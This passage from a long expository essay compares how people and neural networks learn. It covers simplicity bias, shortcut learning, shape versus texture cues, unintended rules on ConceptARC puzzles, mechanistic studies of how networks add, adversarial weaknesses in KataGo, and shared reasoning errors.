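In each unit, a fixed curve called the activation function converts the unit's sum into its output. The researchers replaced the standard curve with an adjustable one made of straight segments, and did something similar in the attention layers. They trained the weights on most of the data for a task and shaped the curves on the rest. Several networks shared the same curves so that the curves would not depend on one network's random start. The researchers then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch, on the same task or a different one.

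The new designs did much better on small algorithmic tasks. They learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times as fast, and their results varied less between random starts. But few of these gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks, except between closely related ones such as addition and addition with the digits reversed. On many tasks, a design made for another task did worse than the standard transformer.

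The new designs helped less with language. On a collection of children's stories, they raised next-token accuracy by less than one percentage point at most network sizes, and by 2.4 points at best. The gains were relatively larger for computer code, and designs made for one collection of text or code worked about as well on the others. Standard transformers therefore seem close to a good design for language but much further from one for arithmetic.

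This weakens the idea that one architecture can be the best for a vast range of tasks. It is weaker evidence against Goldblum and colleagues' claim that one learner with a mild preference for simplicity can handle many problems, because a design can be good at many things without being the best at any of them. Teney and colleagues also used networks that are tiny by current standards, and did not try to find curves that suit several tasks at once. They acknowledge that the advantage of specialized designs could shrink with more data.

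Activation functions can even reverse the simplicity bias. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites earlier work by Teney and colleagues on networks whose special activation functions bias them towards complexity. A preference for simple functions is therefore not inevitable in neural networks, though it is common in the designs that engineers use.

### Whether people and networks find the same things simple

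What people learn easily overlaps somewhat with what networks tend to compute. Feldman's volunteers learned a rule more easily when its shortest formula was short, and Valle Pérez and colleagues found that random networks produce functions with short formulas more often. But the two experiments measured different things, because the volunteers were learning from examples and the random networks had not been trained.

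Parity shows why it is not enough to call both preferences a bias towards simplicity. With only "and", "or" and "not", the shortest formula for the parity of three inputs uses those inputs ten times in total. If the formula can also use "either one or the other, but not both", three times are enough. The list of outputs for three inputs is 01101001, and adding an input extends the list with a copy of itself in which the 0s and 1s are swapped. A short program can therefore produce parity for any number of inputs, although parity has the highest possible sensitivity. Parity can be simple and still rare under the bound on P(f), which only limits how common complex functions can be.

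Kolmogorov complexity also depends on vocabulary, because it is defined relative to a particular programming language. Switching to another language changes the length of the shortest program by at most the length of a translator between the two. The difference hardly matters for a large collection of photographs, but it can change which of two short rules, such as "hot" and "zot" in the oatmeal example, has the shorter program.

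A narrower claim, which is easier to test, is that people and transformers both have trouble with functions whose output flips whenever any one input changes, at least when they answer immediately. The sentence about the man and the tie, with its five uses of "not", is a parity problem, and people solve it by counting the uses of "not" or by switching back and forth at each one. Transformers also do better when they write down the result after each step. Even if further experiments confirm the resemblance, the causes could differ. The difficulty for transformers comes largely from averaging over many inputs, whereas people may lose track of how many times they have switched.

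## How training data decide between the intended rule and a shortcut

A network's design makes some rules easier to learn than others, but the training data determine how much each rule improves accuracy in training. Suppose a network learns to recognize cows from 100 photographs of cows and 100 of other animals. Ninety-five of the cows are standing on grass, and none of the other animals are. A rule based only on the background classifies 195 of the 200 photographs correctly. Learning what a cow looks like would improve accuracy only on the other five, which show cows on beaches or roads.

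Gradient descent can make this imbalance worse. With the usual loss for classification, the push from each photograph is proportional to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong answer. At the start, that probability is 50%, so the 95 cows on grass contribute 95 × 0.5 = 47.5 units of push towards anything that sets cows apart, including their shape. A large patch of green is probably easier to learn than an animal seen from many angles, so suppose the network learns the background first and becomes 99% sure of these 95 cows. Their combined push falls to 95 × 0.01 = 0.95, and the network learns almost nothing more about the animal from them. The push from each of the other five is still large, but the network can classify them correctly by memorizing the five photographs.

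A test on new photographs from the same source would not reveal the problem. On 100 such photographs of cows, the background rule would again get about 95 right, while a network that used the animal's appearance might get only about 90. On 100 photographs of cows on beaches, the background rule would get none right and the other network would still get about 90.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this shortcut learning and describes real cases, including networks that fail to recognize cows on beaches. Another network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had largely learned to recognize which hospital took them, for instance from a metal token in the image. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, this worked until the network was given scans from new hospitals.

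A simple example is a network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules work: looking at the shape, looking at the position, and counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A fully connected network learned the position rule and could only guess at random when the shapes moved. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it processes every position in the same way. Whether a network learns a shortcut therefore depends on its design as well as its training data.

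More data of the same kind may not stop a network from learning a shortcut. In a million cow photographs with the same mix, 95% still show grass. The 50,000 exceptions would be much harder to memorize than five in a set of 100, so the network would be more likely to learn to recognize the animal, but Geirhos and colleagues found that even very large data sets usually contain shortcuts.

Animals and people take shortcuts too. Rats once found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they had seemed to be telling apart subtle colors despite their poor color vision. Students can do well on a multiple-choice exam by memorizing a chapter without understanding it. People also recognize objects faster in familiar surroundings, though they depend much less on the background than networks do.

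### Shape and texture

An animal's coat can serve as a shortcut just as its background can. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these pictures with a program that repaints one image in the style of another. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, with instructions that favored neither shape nor texture. The researchers gave the same pictures to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs.

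The shape score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape score} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

People scored 96%. The networks scored between 17% and 43%, with 22% for ResNet-50, a widely used design.

The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. When they trained ResNet-50 on these pictures, its shape score rose to 81%. The architecture was the same, so the original preference for texture came largely from the training data.

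Another of their experiments helps explain why networks trained on ordinary photographs learn to rely on texture. They used a network that could examine only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and could not relate distant parts of the picture. Out of 1,000 possible labels, its five best guesses included the correct one for 70% of ImageNet photographs. When they trained and tested the same design on the repainted pictures, the figure was only 10%.

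Later researchers found faults in the conflict test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. Many of the pictures are also hard to make out. When convolutional networks could choose from all the labels they knew, they identified, on average, the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%.

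Texture also fills the background of each picture, which gives it an advantage. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that people in the original experiment answered by clicking icons that showed outlines, which may have steered them towards shape. The researchers replaced the conflict test with one that weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of each viewer's accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

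| Viewer | Cut into 9 shuffled pieces | Cut into 36 shuffled pieces | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy when images were cut into small pieces and shuffled. Shuffling leaves most of the texture intact, so a network that relied on texture alone should have lost little accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the contours of an object's parts. CLIP, which was trained to match photographs with written descriptions, came closest to people.

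The experiment involved only 20 people, and a ResNet-50 had recognized most of the pictures with great confidence. Newer training methods also use altered pictures, some of which may resemble the shuffled ones. Even so, the two ResNet-50 rows are further evidence that one architecture can learn quite different solutions.

The subject of the pictures also matters. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 in the same way on everyday photographs, medical images and satellite images. The networks relied most on shape for everyday photographs. Color mattered more for medical images, and texture for satellite images. Relying on texture makes sense for satellite images because fields and housing estates have typical textures but no typical outline, so texture is part of the intended rule.

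The training objective also affects how much a model relies on shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that models that learn to generate images rely on shape much more than traditional convolutional networks do. A network that only classifies images can use any feature that separates the categories, whereas one that generates them has to get the outline right. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that models also come to rely on shape when their training sequence is modeled on how human vision develops.

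The contrast between networks that rely on texture and people who rely on shape therefore fits the networks of 2018 better than those of 2025 and 2026. Newer models can still strongly favor one cue over another. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models that take both images and text on color words printed in ink of a different color. The models consistently favored the word over the ink color.

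### Which categories people and networks confuse

Two viewers can recognize the same number of pictures and still make different mistakes. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) examines whether viewers confuse two categories equally often in each direction. If a viewer calls 10% of dogs "cat" but only 4% of cats "dog", the difference for that pair is 6 percentage points.

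The analysis used existing data from people and networks that had sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, which make 120 pairs. People showed a difference in 71% of the pairs, averaging only 4 points, while networks showed one in 54%, averaging 14 points. Networks tended to put many different things into the same few categories, while people's errors were spread more widely.

Training on distorted pictures weakened the networks' strongest confusions but did not produce the human pattern. In two groups of networks trained this way, the average difference fell to about 3 points, slightly below the human figure, but it still affected only 50% of the pairs in one group and 58% in the other.

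The count of affected pairs includes even tiny differences, so it depends partly on how many errors a viewer makes and how many pictures it sees. Caglar and colleagues also tested 15 newer designs, including transformers, and found that the confusions of these designs were still more lopsided than people's. They used a single overall measure for this test, so the result does not establish that the newer designs have the same few strong confusions as the older ones.

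### Patterns with and without a rule

Nobody can state the intended rule exactly for photographs, but researchers can for the game used in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023). The player sees a 7-by-7 board of covered tiles with one red tile showing, and has to uncover all the other red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. On some boards, the red tiles follow a rule, such as forming a rectangle, a pyramid or a symmetrical pattern.

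For each of eight rules, the researchers also made statistically similar boards that did not come from the rule. To do this, they trained a network to predict the color of a hidden tile from all the other tiles. Then they started with a random board, hid one tile at a time, and recolored it to match the network's prediction, going over the whole board 20 times. The resulting boards had about as many red tiles as the originals, and neighboring tiles matched about as often, but a "pyramid" might have a piece missing or a bump on one side.

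A player who uses the rule should do better on the rule-based boards than on the matched boards, while one who relies on which tiles tend to go together should do about equally well on both. People did better on the rule-based boards, but the networks, which had trained on many boards of each type, did better on the matched boards. On rule-based boards, people beat the main network for seven of the eight rules. On matched boards, the network had a small overall lead that was not statistically significant.

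Individual moves fit this explanation. On one partly uncovered symmetrical board, the network tended to choose a tile that symmetry guaranteed to be blue, while most people chose one that had to be red. Some networks trained only on rule-based boards did better on matched boards, which they had never seen. Three other network designs, including a transformer, also did better on the matched boards overall.

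There were exceptions. People did no better on symmetrical boards than on their matched versions, and the main network did better on real rectangles and crosses. The comparison also has two weaknesses. A neural network generated the matched boards, so they may contain patterns that suit other neural networks. And people already knew what a rectangle is, while the networks had seen only boards. The results are good evidence only that small networks trained on a single game can miss its rule.

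### Correct answers from unintended rules

Large models trained on much broader data can also find unintended rules. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 colored-grid puzzles. The puzzles are like those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus but simpler, and each involves a basic concept such as "above and below" or "inside and outside".

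The models received the grids either as images or as text, with a number from 0 to 9 standing for each color. They had to produce the transformed grid and describe the rule. The researchers then judged whether each rule used the intended concept, fit the examples in some other way, or was wrong.

One puzzle shows a row of colors, each represented by a number, and the answer is the color in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This fit the examples and gave the correct answer only because of how the colors happened to be numbered. In another puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead removed the two smallest shapes, using the color numbers to break ties, which fit the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

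| Solver and input | Correct grids | Of these, intended rule | Unintended rule that fit | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| Gemini, text | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Claude, text | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% |
| o3, images | 29% | 70% | 19% | 11% |
| Gemini, images | 6% | 79% | 4% | 18% |
| Claude, images | 7% | 58% | 6% | 33% |
| People, images | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% |

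With text, about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The researchers could not classify 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids. Excluding those raises the human figure to about 9%, which is still well below the models' figures.

The models got far fewer grids right when they received images. Gemini produced the correct grid for only 6% of the puzzles but described the intended rule for 24%. Many of its errors came from misreading the size of the grid or the position of an object. Accuracy therefore understated how well the models grasped the concepts from images, although it had overstated this for text.

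The numbers matter for the same reason "zot" mattered in the oatmeal example. "Take the largest number" is a short rule for a solver given numbers, but someone looking at colors has no such rule. People might use similar shortcuts if given the text version, but nobody has tested this. The shortcuts also had other causes. Some rules checked whether neighboring cells were connected instead of recognizing an object, and one identified the bottom shape in a stack by how densely its color filled the surrounding box.

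A model's description of its rule may not reflect how it found the answer. The described rule agreed with the model's grid in more than 90% of the cases, which suggests but does not prove that the model used the rule. The models also did not settle on one rule per puzzle. When the researchers ran 48 test grids three times, only about 55% of the descriptions got the same rating every time.

Beger and colleagues also tested a later model, GPT-5.2, on the original puzzles. When they replaced the ten numbers with symbols such as "&" and "@", its accuracy fell from 77–81% to 63–67% on the first version of the corpus, and from about 23% to 13–17% on the second. They suspect that training had fitted the model too closely to the number codes. The symbols might also be harder for a language model to read as a grid. In either case, its success depended partly on which characters were used to write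 the puzzles, which should not matter.

### Repetition and variety

These experiments compared people and networks with very different histories. The two can respond much more alike when they learn the same new task from the same kind of data. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) trained 530 people and many small transformers on a task they could solve by rule or by memory.

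Each trial showed a ring of pictures and numbers, with another picture in the center. The intended rule was to find the matching picture in the ring and give the number three steps clockwise from it. Nobody explained this rule to the learner. Each central picture always had the same answer during training, so the learner could also memorize the answer for each picture.

The researchers varied how often each picture appeared in the center. The *k*-th most common picture appeared in proportion to

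$$\frac{1}{k^{\alpha}}$$

When α is 0, all the pictures are equally common. When α is 4, the most common one appears in 92% of the trials, so remembering a single answer is enough to be right that often. As with the cows on grass, learning the rule then helps on only a few examples.

After training, one test used new pictures, so only the rule worked. Another showed a familiar picture in the center but left its match out of the ring, so only memory worked. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time on either test.

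| Learner and training | Correct by rule | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| People, all pictures equally common | 86% | 7% |
| Transformers, all pictures equally common | nearly 100% | about 10% |
| People, one picture in 92% of trials | 17% | 97% |
| Transformers, one picture in 92% of trials | about 10% | nearly 100% |

People and transformers both switched from using the rule to relying on memory at around α = 1. When half of the trials used equally common pictures and half used a skewed selection, 34% of people and 62% of transformers learned to use both the rule and memory. Two older network designs learned the training task but not the rule, so varied data were not enough without a suitable architecture.

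The order of the trials affected people and transformers differently. People who saw the varied trials first were better at using the rule than people who saw the repetitive ones first, and remembered the repeated pictures just as well. Transformers learned whichever strategy suited the first half of training, then lost it as they learned the other.

### Simple examples first

The order of training examples can also help networks. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, asked 207 people to sort drawings of bugs into "good" and "bad". There were eight kinds of bug, defined by three yes/no features. A single feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six kinds and the wrong answer for the other two. They trained one small network for each person, on the same 240 examples that person saw and in the same order.

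Both people and networks tended to learn the one-feature rule first and apply it to the exceptions, so at first they did worse than chance on those. The table shows how many had learned both the rule and its exceptions by the final test.

| Order of training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule first, with more and more exceptions | 65% | 51% |
| Same mix throughout | 44% | 41% |
| Many exceptions at first, then fewer | 19% | 29% |

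Starting with the rule also made people more accurate on the six ordinary bugs, but it made the networks slightly less accurate. This drop disappeared when the networks received a final block of training with the usual mix. The researchers had adjusted the networks' learning rate and internal noise to match people's average results, which accounts for some of the networks' resemblance to people. But starting with the rule helped the networks with exceptions in 34 of the 35 settings tried.

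Earlier experience changed how much the order mattered. In a second experiment with 1,027 people, some first practiced a task that depended on one feature, and others practiced a task that required combining two. Starting with the rule then helped the first group more than the second with the exceptions, and networks showed the same pattern. Rubruck and colleagues' explanation is that practice with one feature leaves little trace of the other features in a network's internal activity, and a gradual increase in exceptions helps restore that trace.

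The gradual increase may also explain why order helped these networks but not Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's transformers. The bug networks' training still included ordinary examples as the exceptions became more common, while the transformers' training switched abruptly from one kind of trial to the other. The two experiments also used different tasks and architectures, so testing this explanation would require training the same network on the same task twice, once with a gradual change and once with an abrupt one.

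## Whether the same answers come from the same procedure

Beger and colleagues asked models to describe the rules they used on ConceptARC, and found that some correct answers came from unintended rules. But a model's description of its rule can be wrong. To find out how a network gets its answers, researchers search its internal activity for patterns that could carry out a step of the calculation, then remove or change those patterns and check whether the answers change as expected. Arithmetic is a good place to start because we know the right answers and several ways of reaching them.

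### Adding on a clock

Eight hours after 7 o'clock, it is 3 o'clock. One way to work this out is to treat each hour as 30° of rotation. Then 7 becomes 210° and 8 becomes 240°, which add up to 450°. Taking away a full turn of 360° leaves 90°, which is 3 o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small transformer had learned to add this way. Their "clock" had 113 hours, and they trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Nothing in the input told the network that the numbers had an order, let alone that they formed a circle. It learned to represent each number by the cosine and sine of an angle, then combined the angles using formulas from school trigonometry, such as

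$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

For 7 and 8 on an ordinary clock, this gives (−0.87 × −0.5) − (−0.5 × −0.87) = 0, which is the cosine of 90°.

The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score. If *a* and *b* are the numbers to add and *P* is the number of hours on the clock, the score is roughly

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{360^\circ \times k\,(a+b-c)}{P}\right)$$

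Each *k* is a speed at which the numbers go around the circle. With *k* = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 on a 12-hour clock, and the answers on either side of it score almost as high, at 0.87. If we add a second circle with *k* = 5, on which each hour is 150°, the right answer scores 2, its neighbors score 0, and no other answer scores more than 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five speeds.

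Removing those five speeds from the network's activity reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. These results are much better evidence than finding circles in the activity, because a pattern can be present without affecting the answer.

The network first memorized the training pairs, getting them all right while failing on most new ones. It got nearly all the new pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation method had been developing gradually before this jump in accuracy. The jump came when weight decay, a part of the training procedure that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorized answers. In these experiments, networks trained without weight decay or a similar pressure did not switch from memorization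 to the rotation method.

### The clock and the pizza

A small change in design may be enough to change the method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network to add on a 59-hour clock. The first, a standard transformer, seemed to use the rotation method, which they call the clock. The second had fixed attention, so it could not adjust how much weight each number received. It also placed the numbers on a circle, but it took the point halfway between them instead of adding their angles.

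The table shows both methods on a 12-hour clock for four pairs that add up to 3. The circle has a radius of 1.

| Pair | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of the halfway point | Pizza: distance from the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 90° | 225° | 0.97 |
| 1 and 2 | 90° | 45° | 0.97 |
| 12 and 3 | 90° | 45° | 0.71 |
| 5 and 10 | 90° | 225° | 0.26 |

The directions 45° and 225° are opposite, so all four halfway points lie on one line through the center. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by checking which line the halfway point is closest to. This divides the circle like a pizza, with two opposite slices for each answer.

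This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different answers, but their halfway points all fall at the center, where the slices meet. The network compensated by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. It got 33% of the answers right with only one circle left in place and 91% with three.

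Zhong and colleagues suggest that a network's design favors one method or the other because the clock method requires multiplication, which attention can do, while the pizza method requires only something like an absolute value, which the network's ordinary units can compute easily. The two methods should also produce different outputs. A pizza network should be less confident when adding 5 and 10 than when adding 7 and 8, although the answer is 3 in both cases, while a clock network should be equally confident in both.

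Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the two networks differ in this way. They analyzed hundreds of networks, looking at whole groups of units instead of one unit at a time, and re-examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The supposed clock network had the same pizza-like disc of halfway points as the other one. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already argued that these networks share one abstract method despite differences in detail.

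Some of this disagreement is about how much detail a procedure includes. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also studied a design that receives the two numbers side by side and keeps both angles separate in its first layer, instead of merging them into a halfway point. They count this as the same general method because the disc is a flattened version of the richer pattern. Someone studying which pairs of numbers a network has trouble with might reasonably count it as a different method.

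Researchers' tools can also make a procedure look stranger than it is. Earlier work had suggested that networks multiply on a clock by a different and much messier method than they use for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the mess came from analyzing multiplication with mathematics suited to addition. A more suitable analysis shows that the network converts multiplication into addition. On a 7-hour clock, for example, 3² = 9 leaves 2 after taking away multiples of 7, and 3³ = 27 leaves 6. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents to get 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 5, just as 2 × 6 = 12 does.

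### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Those networks did only clock arithmetic. Large language models learn ordinary addition along with everything else in their training text, but they seem to use some of the same methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix. A helix goes around like a circle but also rises, so it can represent both a number's position in a cycle and its overall size. They propose that the models add by a version of the clock method.

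Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model uses two paths at once. One estimates the sum by adding "something near 36" and "something near 60" to get a total near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

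The component for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that did not look like arithmetic. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering implied a starting year of 1959. It predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the component with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So the model built its answers from memorized facts rather than simply memorizing the answer to each sum.

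When asked how it got 95, the model gave the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Anthropic also warns that its technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short inputs, and that the tools may introduce patterns that aren't in the model.

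People also use several methods to add 36 and 59. On paper, most adults use the school method and carry the 1. In their heads, they may add 60 to 36 and take away 1, or add the tens before the units. Like the model, they remember the sums of single digits and can estimate a total without calculating it. But a person using the school method works through the columns in order, while the model estimated the total and found its last digit in parallel.

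People, like machines, don't always follow the rules they can state. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) cites an experiment in which people could correctly explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones, yet often mistook 798 for an odd number. Many who got it right still said that 798 was "less even" than 400.

### Predicting orbits without a law of force

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits and how fast the planets move along them. Isaac Newton later derived these patterns from a law of force, in which the pull between two bodies depends on their masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ and the distance *r* between them:

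$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *G* is a constant. Both approaches can predict where a planet will be next month. But Newton's law also applies to falling objects and tides, because it describes the cause of the motion and not only its shape.

Vafa and colleagues used orbits to test whether a network that predicts well has found the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), they trained a transformer on sequences of planetary positions until it could predict future positions accurately. Then they adapted it to new tasks and examined how it generalized. A model that had recovered Newtonian mechanics should treat two situations alike when they match in the quantities that determine motion in Newton's theory. The transformer showed only a weak tendency to do this. When the researchers trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a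 nonsensical law of gravity.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure occurred even though the model was about the size of GPT-2 and was trained on 20 billion tokens, and says the reason is unclear.

The result shows that accurate predictions do not guarantee that a model has learned a general law, but there are several objections to the test. The original training did not require the model to output forces, so nothing in that training favored representing them in a form that further training could easily use. Physicists can also predict orbits from energy, without calculating forces, and a search for Newton's quantities might miss an equivalent method. The mistake about clock multiplication shows how easily this could happen. Few people could work out a law of gravity from a list of positions either, and even Kepler did not.

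These objections weaken the claim that the model has no understanding of orbits more than they weaken the practical warning. Whatever method the model used, it did not give a consistent answer to a closely related question, even after some training on that question. An engineer would need to test the model separately before using it for anything except predicting similar orbits.

### Weak spots in Go and new ideas in chess

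Differences in procedure can stay hidden until somebody looks for a case where the procedures give different answers. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The best programs have been far stronger than any person for years, which might suggest that they understand everything good players do.

In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it played ordinary Go badly. It won by letting KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late. A strong amateur learned this strategy and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. Good human players can see that a surrounded ring is in danger,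 so KataGo evidently evaluated the safety of groups in some other way, which almost always gave the right answer in normal games.

This weakness was harder to fix than to find. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses: training on positions that contained the attack, training repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing the convolutional network with a transformer. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, often with another version of the ring. The transformer was vulnerable too, so the convolutional design cannot be the whole explanation.

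DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. According to a 2021 analysis that Nanda and colleagues describe, it picked up many human chess concepts early in training and then reinvented much of human opening theory. Learning to play the same game well led to some of the same ideas, as we would expect if goals shape solutions.

AlphaZero also learned some concepts that were missing from human games. Schut and colleagues (2025) searched its internal activity for such concepts that another network could learn from examples. They showed four leading grandmasters chess positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four did better on new positions of the same kind afterwards. Four players is a very small sample, and practice with unusual puzzles may have contributed to the improvement. Still, people may be able to learn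 parts of a machine's solution that they had not found themselves.

### Naming a person and writing a formula

Researchers cannot remove a step from a person's mental calculation, so they compare people with language models mostly by which problems are easy for each and what mistakes each makes.

In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) gave 32 people and five language models a list of relationships among six characters. Some questions asked for a person, such as "Amber's parent's friend". Others asked for the same phrase written as a formula, friend(parent(amber)). People named the right person 83% of the time and wrote the right formula 71% of the time. Models were better at writing formulas, with 95% correct, than at naming the person, with 80% correct. The models' averages include longer phrases that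 people never saw, but models were still better at formulas, and people at naming the person, when the researchers compared only the short phrases.

Evelo and colleagues connect this to experience. People constantly use language to pick out people and things, while models learn from text and are good at translating it from one form to another. A solver can write the formula in English just by rearranging the words, without using the list of relationships.

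The evidence for the human half of the pattern is weaker. When the formulas used ordinary English words, people found them no harder than naming the person. They got only 53% right when arbitrary letters stood for the names and relationships, so that the answer looked like x(k(h)). Their difficulty may come more from the unfamiliar notation than from how they understand phrases. The models' difficulty with naming people also seems fixable, because a version of one model trained to reason had a smaller gap than the ordinary version.

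### Coffee, stew and everyday reasoning

Studdiford and Lupyan found more similarity between people and language models. They asked 142 people and 46 models two-choice questions about everyday events. In one question, a drink or food is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the solver has to say whether the drink or food gets warmer or colder. When it was coffee, 79% of people correctly chose "colder", but when it was stew, fewer than 1% did. A solver that used a general rule about heat would give the same answer for both, since neither is on the stove.

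Models made mistakes similar to people's. Gemma-4-12B, a model from Google, matched people most closely. Its performance across question types correlated with people's at 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the match on individual questions was weaker.

The researchers then examined the models' attention heads, the separate parts that make up each attention layer. They changed one detail of a question at a time, sometimes altering the right answer (replacing "north" with "south") and sometimes not (replacing a painting with a mountain). This let them identify heads that responded mainly to the abstract relationship and heads that responded mainly to the particular objects. Disabling the object heads made the models much less like people, while disabling the relationship heads affected the resemblance less than disabling heads at random.

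Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and models relies heavily on matching patterns. Their experiments support this well for models but only indirectly for people, because two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons. Some answers may not be mistakes in the usual sense, since someone who reads about stew and then a stove may reasonably assume that the stove is there to heat the stew. People tended to repeat their errors when they saw a question again, which rules out pure guessing but doesn't rule out such assumptions.

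The resemblance was also weaker in the strongest models, because they avoided many of the errors people made. People averaged 71%, while GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%. The researchers could not inspect the internal activity of these two models.

### Programs that reproduce mistakes

When several procedures could produce the right answer, a wrong answer may reveal more about which one was used. Psychologists have long explained children's arithmetic mistakes as small bugs in a correct method. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to 6,261 different wrong answers that people gave to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus.

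For each puzzle, the researchers started with a short program that carried out the correct rule. A language model proposed changes to a few lines, and the researchers kept a changed program only if its output matched the person's wrong answer, allowing for a couple of stray tiles on larger grids. They did the same for errors by two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. The changed programs reproduced about half of people's wrong attempts and 51–63% of the models'.

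In one puzzle, the solver had to color the odd shape out red and the others blue. A common human error matched a program that colored the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third. Of the human errors that the programs reproduced, 21% matched a rule that fit some of the examples but not all. Another 2% matched a rule that fit every example, so the person had found a legitimate alternative to the intended rule.

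The programs behind people's errors also tended to be simpler than the correct ones. On puzzles with hand-written solutions, they were 19% shorter on average. The method tends to shorten programs, so LeGris and colleagues also ran it on correct answers, and those programs were only 5% shorter. The programs behind the models' errors were simpler too, and more so when the models did less reasoning. Compared with programs for correct answers, those for GPT-OSS-120B's errors were 19% shorter at high effort and 29% shorter at low effort. This supports the view that limited resources lead very different learners to rules that are good enough.

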